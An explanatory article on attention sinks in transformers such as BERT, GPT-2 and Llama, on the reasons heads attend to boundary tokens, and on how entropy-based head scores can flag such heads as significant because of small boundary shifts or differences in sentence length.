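# Attention heads that score as significant but attend mainly to [CLS] and final tokens

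## Attention heads, special tokens and head scores

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors in each layer. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's vector to another's, and each layer has several working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so researchers can inspect the weights to see which tokens the head draws on. Much of what people know about heads comes from studying the weights in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

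Transformers have too many attention heads for anyone to look at every head's attention maps over thousands of sentences, so analysts give each head a score, sort the heads by it and inspect the ones at the top. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base model with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total, and a large model with 24 layers of 16, or 384. Later models have far more. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,024 heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 16,128 in the largest. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer that starts from a scatter plot of heads, with a metric of the user's choice on each axis, because heads at the extremes are often doing something interpretable. Sometimes, though, the top-scoring head attends almost entirely to [CLS], the token that BERT's tokenizer places before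 the text, and to the last token or two.

### The attention matrix and the head's output

For an input of n tokens, a head produces an n-by-n matrix A. The entry A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. Row i belongs to the query token, the one whose vector the head is about to update, and column j belongs to the token that receives the attention. To get the weights, the head turns each token's vector into a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, and compares queries with keys:

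A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key vector. The division makes each row sum to one. A head therefore has no setting for "attend to nothing": even where no token is relevant, the row still distributes a full unit of weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at token i as

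y_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j)

Here x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the layer, and f is the value transformation followed by the head's output matrix. The model adds y_i to the vector of token i. Token j's contribution depends on both the weight A_ij and the size of f(x_j), so a large weight contributes little when f(x_j) is very small. Value-weighted attention multiplies A_ij by the size of f(x_j), but most scores used to rank heads use A alone.

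### Special tokens and boundary tokens

Special tokens are tokens that the tokenizer adds to the text. BERT's tokenizer puts [CLS], for "classification", at the start of every input. It puts [SEP], for "separator", after each text, only to mark where the text ends, so a pair such as a question and a passage has two [SEP] tokens. The sentence "The cat sat." becomes six tokens: [CLS], "the", "cat", "sat", the full stop and [SEP]. When someone fine-tunes BERT to classify texts (trains it further on labelled examples), the new output layer takes only the final vector of [CLS] as input. Devlin and colleagues treat that vector as a summary of the whole sequence and ignore it for other kinds of task.

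Generative models such as Llama use BOS (beginning of sequence) and EOS (end of sequence) tokens. Developers join the training documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length. A BOS before each document or an EOS after it marks where two documents meet. Barbero and colleagues note that one of the two is usually enough.

A token's position affects how heads treat it more than whether it is a special token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models under several arrangements of BOS and EOS. When training had not fixed BOS in first place, the heads still attended mainly to whichever token came first, special or not. The term "boundary tokens" therefore covers the first token and the last one or two tokens of a sequence, whether they are special tokens or closing punctuation. In the cat sentence these are [CLS], the full stop and [SEP]; the three words are content tokens.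 The [SEP] in the middle of a pair is a special token but not a boundary token, so an analysis of paired inputs should count it separately.

### Rows, columns and masks

"Attention on [CLS]" can mean how much each token attends to [CLS], which is the [CLS] column, or how much [CLS] attends to each token, which is the [CLS] row. A head can have a strong pattern in one and almost nothing in the other. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) gives an example from a model that cuts an image into patches, treats the patches as tokens and adds a CLS token in front. In one head of layer 11, the CLS column was too faint to notice, but the CLS row showed four distinct groups of patches.

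In a BERT classifier, only the [CLS] output of the last layer reaches the classification layer, so in a last-layer head only the [CLS] row of the attention matrix affects the predicted class. A score averaged over all rows mostly reflects the other rows. The [CLS] row also changes with training. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured its entropy, a measure of spread, in the pre-trained model. The last-layer average was 3.89 nats, about as broad as even attention over 49 tokens, on passages of at most 128 tokens. In fine-tuned models, according to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on all but three tasks, where it attended most to punctuation.

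BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. GPT-style models, including Llama, are causal, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. All n tokens can therefore attend to the first token, but only the last token can attend to the last position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row of A is always a 1 followed by zeros, and attention never brings anything from other tokens into its vector, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

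A causal mask shifts attention toward the first token even in a head with no preferences. If a head spreads each row evenly over the tokens the mask allows, then with ten tokens every column averages 0.10 in an encoder, while in a causal model the first column averages 0.29 and the last 0.01. Heads that attend to final tokens from all over the sentence are therefore found in encoders, and boundary attention in a causal model is mostly attention to the first token. The final row of a causal model, which is used for the next-token prediction, may still have a large weight on the last token, but this is the last token attending to itself.

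### Common scores

A scalar metric is one number that summarises a head's attention. Entropy is probably the most familiar. For row i it is

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log A_ij

which is zero when one token takes all the weight and log n when all n tokens share it equally. Analysts average H_i over rows and then over inputs. Since the ceiling rises with n, some divide by log n to get a score between 0 and 1, as *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does for image patches. The order of averaging matters too. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), on a transformer for tabular data, takes the entropy of each sample before averaging, and describes the reverse order as naive. If one averages the matrices first, a head that attends sharply to a different token in each input comes out as diffuse.

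The largest weight in each row, max_j A_ij, averaged over rows, is a cruder measure of concentration. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, call this average the "confidence" of a head and exclude the end-of-sentence token because it is "not a real token". AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, includes [CLS] and [SEP] when computing the same average on BERT. This choice can reverse a ranking of heads. A head that gives the end token a weight of 0.95 in every row scores 0.95 when that token is included and at most 0.05 when it is excluded, unless the analyst rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

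Mean attention distance is the average number of positions between a token and the tokens it attends to:

D = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij |i − j|

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used a version of the distance score on GPT-2 and found the longest distances in the deepest layers. They left out attention to the first token, which affects the score because that token is far from most of the others. Distance is also separate from entropy, because a head can attend to nearby tokens and still spread its weight evenly over many of them.

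Any of these numbers can feed a class difference. The analyst computes the metric for each input, sorts the inputs into two groups and compares the groups, once per head. With N matched pairs of inputs, the paired t-test takes the difference d within each pair and forms

t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √N)

*When Context Misleads* (2026) maps how attention entropy differs between two experimental conditions for each head of several language models. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes a variant of entropy for each head and uses it to separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

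If 144 heads are each tested at a 5% threshold, about seven will pass even if no head differs between the groups. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) therefore applies a false-discovery-rate correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the heads that pass. Its score is also unusually specific, since it subtracts a head's attention to the preceding word in general from its attention to the word that disambiguates a sentence. Eleven heads of the larger model passed after the correction. The correction guards only against chance differences, so a real difference in attention to [SEP] would pass as easily as one in attention to a verb.

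### Boundary share and degenerate heads

Shuffling the columns of the attention matrix A doesn't change the entropy or the largest weight, so a weight of 0.9 on [CLS] counts the same as a weight of 0.9 on the subject of the sentence. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) states that lower entropy means more concentrated attention, but not necessarily attention to relevant positions. In its experiments, models with heads of dimension 256 and 512 had similar average entropies but different retrieval scores.

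The boundary share, s, supplies part of the missing information. For one row, it is the sum of A_ij over the boundary tokens, and for a head, it is the average of that sum over rows and inputs. The content share is c = 1 − s. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, divide rows similarly but set apart a single attention sink, a token that receives much attention although it contributes little information. Each row then consists of the sink's share and a distribution over the remaining tokens, and they criticize one-number summaries for mixing the two.

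A value of s is hard to interpret without a baseline. If an encoder head spread its attention evenly, three boundary tokens would receive 0.30 of the weight in a ten-token sentence and 0.02 in a 128-token passage. Clark and colleagues make this kind of comparison for [SEP], which occurs twice in most of their 128-token passages. Even attention would give the two tokens a combined 1/64 of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, [SEP] receives more than half of all attention.

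Position-resolved analysis examines the attention at each token position separately. In the simplest version, the analyst plots the average attention weight in each column, with one curve per class, and looks for positions where the curves differ.

A degenerate head is one whose boundary share is near one for almost all inputs and whose remaining attention does not depend on content. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that attends to BOS by default but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. On text with few apostrophes, its boundary share would be very high, but the head would not be degenerate because its remaining attention responds precisely to the input. Vig and Belinkov's attention variability can measure this dependence on content. It is based on how far each attention weight deviates from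 its average over many inputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a head that attends purely by position scores zero.

"Degenerate" describes the pattern and does not mean the head is useless. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, object to the common practice of excluding special tokens because, if attention to them matters when the model runs, word-to-word attention alone cannot support conclusions about the head.

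### What a significant difference establishes

If a head passes its test after correction, its attention differs between the two groups in a way that is unlikely to be due to chance. The head may well be responding to content, but the t-statistic is also compatible with the head shifting a few hundredths of its weight from one boundary token to another because the sentences in one group are slightly longer or end in different punctuation.

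Vig and Belinkov ran into a similar problem that didn't involve special tokens. They scored each GPT-2 head by the share of its attention that links words in a grammatical relation. The highest-scoring head, at 0.42, was also the one whose attention depended most on position, with a variability of 0.004. It attends to the previous token, whatever that is, and in their corpus the previous token has a 42% chance of being a grammatical partner. The head's score was accurate but did not reflect sensitivity to grammar.

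AlMarri used attention metrics from a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and tested how well they could predict the same judgment. Four averages per head (entropy, largest weight, attention of tokens to themselves, and asymmetry) gave 576 numbers per sentence, which a linear classifier took as input. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the classifier reached 0.64 on sentences from familiar sources, against 0.60 for BERT itself, and 0.51 on sentences from new sources, against 0.55 for BERT. The metrics clearly carry information about acceptability, but it is impossible to tell from these scores whether that information comes from the words or from [CLS] and [SEP], because both special tokens enter all four averages.

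## Why heads attend to the first and last tokens

Heads that attend mostly to boundary tokens occur in nearly every kind of transformer, so a ranking of heads is likely to include some near the top. Researchers described the pattern in BERT in 2019 and offered a tentative explanation. Later work on generative models supports the core of that explanation and adds several others, not all of which are compatible.

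### The pattern in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia and measured how much attention each head gave to different types of token. Heads in early layers tended to attend to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in late layers to full stops and commas. Many heads spent more than half of their attention on these tokens. The lower-case version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

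These tokens appear in nearly every input. BERT's pre-training, in which the model predicts hidden tokens, never hides [CLS] or [SEP]. Full stops and commas are the most frequent tokens in the data apart from "the". Most punctuation in a Wikipedia paragraph falls inside the text and so belongs to the content tokens. In a single-sentence input, though, the only full stop usually comes right before [SEP], so a head that favours both will appear to attend to the last two tokens.

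*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* sorts about 400 attention maps from fine-tuned models by hand into five recurring types. Maps of the "vertical" type have a few dark columns because nearly every token attends to the same few tokens. They made up 30% of the sample, and another type mixed vertical columns with attention to neighbouring tokens. After fine-tuning, a few heads attended more to meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs or negations, but the weights were negligible next to those on [CLS] and [SEP]. On every task, earlier layers attended more to [CLS] and later layers more to [SEP]. The paper concludes that the columns generally come from pre-training and have little to do with the task.

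### The no-op hypothesis

Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. On this account, the head attends to a special token to change the representation as little as possible. They also considered whether [SEP] collects information about its segment, which other heads then read. They came to doubt this because attention from [SEP] should then spread over the whole segment, but more than 90% of it goes to [SEP] itself and the other [SEP].

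Their best example is head 8-10, the tenth head of layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs. Excluding special tokens, a direct object attends most to the correct verb in 86.8% of cases, while the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance is right in 40.0%. Non-noun tokens mostly attend to [SEP]. Few tokens in a sentence are direct objects, so this head, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, can have a high boundary share even though it responds precisely to the input.

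Clark and colleagues also computed the gradient of BERT's pre-training loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from the same layer on, its gradients are very small. The formula for the head's output, y_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j), helps to interpret this. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to y_i, then

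∂L/∂A_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

which is small if f(x_j) is small, or if it points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Either would fit a no-op. But the test changes one weight and holds the others fixed, which softmax does not allow. Any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens, where f may be large. The small gradients therefore suggest that what the head reads from [SEP] matters little, not that BERT would work equally well if the head attended elsewhere. Clark and colleagues presented the hypothesis as speculation, and it took later experiments to test the mechanism behind it.

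### How softmax produces a default token

Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of all the tokens to the representation. The head changes the representation less if it puts the weight on a single token that it can always locate and that contributes almost nothing to its output.

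Such a token needs a key that scores highly against nearly any query. Suppose that one token has a score of a and the other n − 1 tokens in the row all have a score of zero. The first token's weight is then

e^a / (e^a + n − 1)

To reach a weight of 0.95, the lead a has to be about 5.1 in a sequence of ten tokens and about 7.8 in a sequence of 128. A model can learn a lead this large more easily for a token whose key is nearly the same in every input, because it can align its queries with one fixed direction. [CLS], [SEP] and BOS all have keys like this.

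For the head to be inactive, f(x_j) must also be small for the default token. Barbero and colleagues, among others, found unusually small value vectors there. If f is close to zero there, the head's output in this example is at most about 5% as large as the largest f among the remaining tokens. The output never reaches exactly zero, because softmax gives every visible token some weight.

The head shifts its attention away from the default token when a relevant token appears. If one of the nine other tokens in the short sequence matches the query and scores five points higher than the default token, it gets about 99% of the weight. The head in Gemma 7B that reacts to apostrophes works this way, and head 8-10 in BERT apparently does too.

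*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single-layer softmax model needs an attention sink to solve one kind of task accurately. Each sequence starts with BOS, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding BOS, at the trigger and zero at every other position. Any single-layer softmax model that solves this task with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger.

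The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at a non-trigger position the model keeps a fixed share of its attention weight on content tokens. The output there still has to be zero, so the value transformation must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the same transformation applies at the trigger, where the model has to output the content of those tokens. BOS is the only token whose content the model never has to output, so it is the only token that can take the weight without causing an error.

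For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no weight on BOS, and small trained models behaved accordingly. Because the task has a built-in default output of zero, the theorem doesn't establish how many heads in a real language model work like this, but it does show that sinks are not always an accident of training.

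Whether a head counts as degenerate can depend on the texts used to test it. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues (2024), a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. An analyst who tested only Wikipedia text would probably call this head degenerate. Testing both kinds of text would show a very large and real difference between the two classes.

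### When sinks form

Most experiments on how sinks arise use generative models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token exceeded 0.3 in sequences of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% of those in GPT-2 XL had a sink. With random tokens as input, the shares were still 91% and 70%, so meaningful text was not necessary for sinks to appear.

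When the input was a single token repeated 64 times, the attention sink disappeared in Llama but remained in 62% of GPT-2 XL's heads. Llama has no separate position vectors, so identical tokens produce identical representations. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so the first token still differs from the rest.

Gu and colleagues then trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters under varying conditions. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then grew. They were weaker with a low learning rate and disappeared with too little training data. Moderately strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the share of sink heads from 15% to 41%, but very strong decay damaged the model and removed the sinks. Training a base model further to make it a chat model made little difference in most of the models they compared.

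In Llama 3 8B, the first token attracts so much attention because its key vector points the same way as most queries. The vector's length cannot explain the high scores, since it is shorter than other tokens' keys. In effect, the key acts as a bias that adds a constant to the first token's score in every row.

If so, a model should be able to use an artificial constant instead of the first token. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing to the output. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, 73% of heads had a sink on the artificial key, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they gave the artificial key a large fixed value vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. This is probably the best direct evidence for the no-op hypothesis, since attention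 went to the artificial key when that left the output unchanged.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the need for a default by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight between 0 and 1 without making the row sum to one. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, compared with 18% under softmax. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the share rose to 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, the unscaled sigmoid reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

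### Sinks as a limit on mixing

The no-op hypothesis concerns what a single head does. Barbero and colleagues asked why a whole model would have so many inactive heads, and they answered that these heads limit how much attention mixes information between tokens, since too much mixing is harmful. Each layer replaces part of a token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Over many layers and long texts, the vectors can become too similar for the model to distinguish them. Attention to BOS slows this down because the weight placed on BOS does not mix the other tokens.

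"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" derives an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit adds up all the paths between the two tokens through the layers, multiplying the attention weights along each path, so large weights on BOS make the other paths weaker. The paper tests this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracing the effect through the network. The effect spread much further when BOS was removed from the input.

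This experiment is hard to interpret, however, because removing BOS may do more than remove the sink. In smaller models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always first, deleting it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the model had more or less stopped working. If Gemma depends on BOS similarly, some of the extra spread may come from a general breakdown.

If the argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In models of about 120 million parameters trained on equal amounts of text, sinks were nearly absent at a training length of 128 tokens and became more common as the length increased to 2,048. Barbero and colleagues measured how many heads in the Llama 3.1 models put an average weight above 0.8 on BOS, a strict threshold. The share was about 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.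 The 78% figure is a share of heads, but it is sometimes quoted, including in the paper's own introduction, as the share of attention that goes to BOS. The three models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to specific parameters. GPT-2 adds a constant vector, the query bias b, to every query. The score between tokens i and j therefore includes the term b · (W x_j), where W x_j is the key of token j before any bias is added. This term depends only on j, so it raises or lowers every score in a column by the same amount, producing a vertical stripe.

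The term is unusually large for the first token. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large entries. The key matrix has large weights for exactly these entries in the directions that match the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it while the model ran on 300 inputs of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the input to position 1 in layers 4 to 11.

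| Change to the model | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 28 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position encodings | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest entries | 0.367 |
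| Zero three random sets of key weights | 0.563 |

The first token's position encoding is therefore essential, but its identity makes almost no difference. This finding does not generalize to all transformers, since many have no query bias, and other researchers have found attention sinks in models without feed-forward networks or position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise from different components in different architectures.

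In Llama and Mistral models, attention sinks seem to depend more on the token than on its position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved BOS to position 8 (in their numbering), and a sink appeared there. The strongest head in Llama 3.2 1B gave it an average weight of 0.92, although the first position kept a weight of up to 0.59. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon word, the first position's weight fell below 0.05.

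Differences in training probably account for much of this contrast. In Barbero and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with BOS always first had sinks in 91% of heads when the input included BOS and in almost none when it didn't. A model trained without BOS had sinks on the first token in 65% of heads, whatever that token was. Training can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues placed a fixed token second or third in every training sequence, the sink formed there. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same effect near the start of the text, but when the fixed token came about 16 places in or later, the sink formed on the first token instead. A researcher who omits BOS from the inputs may therefore see quite different attention patterns from one who includes it.

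### Where the explanations agree and compete

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 210 studies and groups the explanations by the question each one addresses. Several are compatible. The constraint that rows sum to one explains why a head needs a default token. The GPT-2 study describes how one model makes a token attract enough attention to serve as that default, and over-mixing is a reason a deep model might benefit from having many inactive heads.

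The best-supported explanation is softmax's constraint that each row of attention weights sum to one. Besides the sigmoid experiments, Su and colleagues cite work that added 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a row sum to less than one. Attention to the first token fell from 65% to 3.3%. Adding 1 is mathematically the same as adding a token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero, so this method is similar to Gu and colleagues' artificial key.

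Over-mixing is harder to establish as a cause. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that a sink is necessary even in a model with one layer, where repeated mixing cannot occur, so sinks can form without over-mixing. But the over-mixing account correctly predicted that models trained on short texts would have very few sinks, which the need for a default does not obviously explain. Both causes may well contribute. Results from models with sigmoid attention do not settle the question, because a head that can lower all its weights can limit mixing without a sink.

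*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* instead describes sinks as an unintended, though possibly helpful, consequence of the causal mask. The mask does favour the first token, but BERT has no causal mask and still concentrates its attention on [SEP], so the mask can explain where a sink forms better than why one forms at all.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) go further in *What are you sinking?*. They regard sinks as reference points that let a model keep its tokens' vectors in a consistent coordinate system, and argue that reliable representations would be impossible without them. This is hard to reconcile with the billion-parameter sigmoid model, which had almost no sinks and predicted text only slightly worse. They also argue that in Llama, which encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, the first token has an advantage because its rotation is zero. This is doubtful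 because rotations affect the attention score only through the difference between them, as the same three researchers point out in their 2026 paper, so a rotation of zero is not special in itself. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in models with no position encoding. Su and colleagues consider the evidence for such geometric explanations mostly correlational.

### What the first token's vector can contain

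In a causal model, the first token can't attend to later tokens, so its vector at each layer depends only on its own embedding. If the first token is always BOS, its vector at each layer is the same for every input.

Ruscio and colleagues (2026) compared the first token's vector across eight prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The vector was identical across prompts at every layer they measured. It was also about 14 times the typical size of vectors later in the text.

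A difference between two classes of text in attention to BOS must therefore come from the later tokens, not from anything stored in BOS. Their queries may match the BOS key more or less closely, and their keys compete with it for weight. Such a difference can still reflect content, because a head that attends more to relevant tokens attends less to BOS.

Qwen models do not add BOS automatically, so their first token is usually the first token of the text, and the sink's vector depends on which token that is. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 3B 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. In one head of layer 5, which put nearly all its attention on that token, the token's identity accounted for 91% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. If the texts in one class tend to start with "The" and those in the other with "I", this head's output could separate the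 classes without any information about the rest of the text.

BERT's [CLS] can attend to every token in the first layer, so from the second layer on, a head that attends to [CLS] may be reading a summary of the whole input. Pre-training encourages [CLS] to hold such a summary to some extent, because BERT uses the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second part of an input really followed the first. [SEP] could collect information in the same way, but BERT learned to have it attend almost entirely to itself and the other [SEP]. Another encoder, or BERT after fine-tuning, might use [SEP] differently. Some special tokens do store information about the input, so a head with a high boundary share in an encoder could be either performing a no-op or reading a summary.

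### Why attention to final tokens belongs mainly to encoders

Heads in causal models don't favour final tokens, partly because the causal mask hides the last position from all earlier tokens. More fundamentally, a causal model computes each token's vector without access to anything that follows, so the vector is the same whether the text stops there or continues. No head can therefore single out a token for being last. An end marker would be recognisable, but no earlier token could attend to it. In BERT, every input ends with a [SEP] that is visible from every position and easy to recognise by its embedding.

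Ruscio and colleagues (2025) found that BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, use tokens at both ends of the sequence as sinks, with the first token dominant in early layers and the last in deeper ones. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models they examined, attention concentrated on BOS alone. Su and colleagues report that some causal models also have sinks on full stops and line breaks, but these occur wherever such tokens appear, not particularly at the end of the text.

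## How a single score makes such a head look significant

A head can attend almost entirely to the two ends of the input and treat every word in between alike, yet its score can still differ enough between two classes of text to rank it first among 144 heads. The example below uses invented numbers, chosen so that the head ignores content.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that every input to a BERT-style encoder has twelve tokens: [CLS], ten content tokens and a final token. Every row of the head's attention matrix is the same, so the entropy of one row is the entropy of the head. The average weights in the two classes are:

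| Token | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Final token | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Each content token | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| All ten content tokens | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The entropy is 0.821 nats in class A and 0.899 in class B. Suppose also that the analyst has 200 sentences per class and that entropy varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sentences are not matched in pairs, so the test is a two-sample t-test:

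t = 0.0784 / (0.05 × √(2/200)) = 0.0784 / 0.005 ≈ 15.7

The p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the standard deviation, is about 1.6. An effect is conventionally considered large if d is above 0.8.

In the example, the head attends equally to all ten content tokens in both classes. The only difference is that in class B, 2% of its total attention has moved from the final token to the content tokens. An analyst who saw only the figures above would probably conclude that the head attends more broadly to class B sentences, since entropy is normally read this way. Clark and colleagues, for example, describe the output of BERT's high-entropy heads as roughly a bag-of-vectors representation of the sentence, meaning an unordered mixture of its words.

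### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a row can be divided exactly into a part that depends on how much attention the content tokens receive and a part that depends on which of them receive it. Let b_j be the fraction of the boundary attention that goes to boundary token j, and k_j the fraction of the content attention that goes to content token j. The actual weights are then s·b_j and c·k_j. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the two groups contribute

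−Σ s b_j log(s b_j) = −s log s + s H(boundary)

−Σ c k_j log(c k_j) = −c log c + c H(content)

where H(boundary) is the entropy of the fractions b_j and H(content) that of the fractions k_j. Adding the two lines gives

H = h(c) + s H(boundary) + c H(content)

with h(c) = −c log c − s log s, the entropy of the two-way split between boundary and content. This is a standard result. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves the general version, the chain rule, and calls it the most important algebraic property of Shannon entropy, while *New identities for the Shannon function and applications* (2021) states the form for two groups. For the example, the terms are:

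| Term | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(c) | 0.168 | 0.227 | +0.059 |
| s H(boundary) | 0.561 | 0.534 | −0.027 |
| c H(content) | 0.092 | 0.138 | +0.046 |
| Total | 0.821 | 0.899 | +0.078 |

H(content) itself is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, in both classes. This is the maximum for ten tokens and means that attention among them is uniform. The last term rises by 0.046 only because c rises from 0.04 to 0.06, so that row of the table is not evidence of a response to content.

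Such a small shift matters so much because the weights are very unequal. Moving a small amount ε of attention from a token with weight p to tokens with weight q raises the entropy by about ε ln(p/q). In a uniform head the logarithm is zero, so the shift barely changes the entropy. In class A it is ln(0.26/0.004), or 4.2, so moving 0.02 of the attention adds about 0.08 nats. If the head instead put all of its content attention in class A on the verb, the entropy would fall by 0.092 nats, so a complete change in which words the head attends to would change the score by about as much as moving 2% of the attention away from the final token.

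The same calculation can also miss a real response. Suppose in a third class the head gives [CLS] 0.70, the final token 0.16 and a single content word 0.14. That word receives 35 times the weight that any content token receives in class A. Yet the entropy is 0.818 nats, compared with 0.821 in class A. With the same sample sizes and spread, t is about 0.5. A ranking by entropy difference would put this comparison near the bottom and the uninformative one at the top.

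*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) applies this split to a language model's next-token probabilities. It separates connectives and formatting, such as "Wait", from all other tokens, which form the content group. It proves that ranking positions in a text by total entropy and ranking them by entropy within the content group can give opposite orders. In a constructed example, the position with the higher total entropy has 0.08 nats of content entropy, and the other has 1.34. The proof requires only a probability distribution divided into two groups, so it also holds for a row of attention weights.

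Papamichalis and Ruane also warn about a mistake in applying the split to averages. Each of the three terms can be averaged over many distributions, and the results still add up to the average entropy. But if an analyst averages c and H(content) separately and then multiplies them, the sum is generally wrong, because the two may vary together. For example, a head might concentrate on one word when it gives more attention to content.

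### Sentence length

Uniform attention over more tokens has a higher entropy, so a head's score depends on the length of the sentence even if the head treats short and long sentences alike. Suppose that class B has the same attention shares as class A, 0.96 on the boundary and 0.04 on content, but that its sentences have 20 content tokens instead of ten. The first two terms of the split stay the same. The third changes from 0.04 ln 10 to 0.04 ln 20, which adds

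0.04 ln 2 = 0.028 nats

With 200 sentences per class and a standard deviation of 0.05, t is about 5.5. The head behaves the same way on both classes, which may differ only in length.

This calculation makes the generous assumption that the content share stays at 0.04 as the sentence grows. Softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of them all, so if the match between queries and keys is unchanged, ten extra content tokens add ten terms to the denominator. The content share then rises to 0.077 and the entropy to 1.041 nats, 0.220 more than in the short sentences, and t is about 44. A seemingly minor difference in sentence length could therefore produce one of the largest test statistics in the analysis.

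The usual adjustment is to divide by log n, as *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* does to compare datasets with 4 and 35 positions per input. This can overcorrect for a head dominated by boundary tokens. When the content share stays at 0.04, only a small part of the entropy grows with length, but the division shrinks all of it, so the normalized score falls from 0.330 at 12 tokens to 0.275 at 22. With the same spread in raw entropy as before, t changes from 5.5 to about 31 in the opposite direction. When the query–key scores stay fixed instead, the division works much better, and the normalized score rises only from 0.330 to 0.337. Heads differ in which case they more closely match, so dividing by log n does not reliably remove the effect of length.

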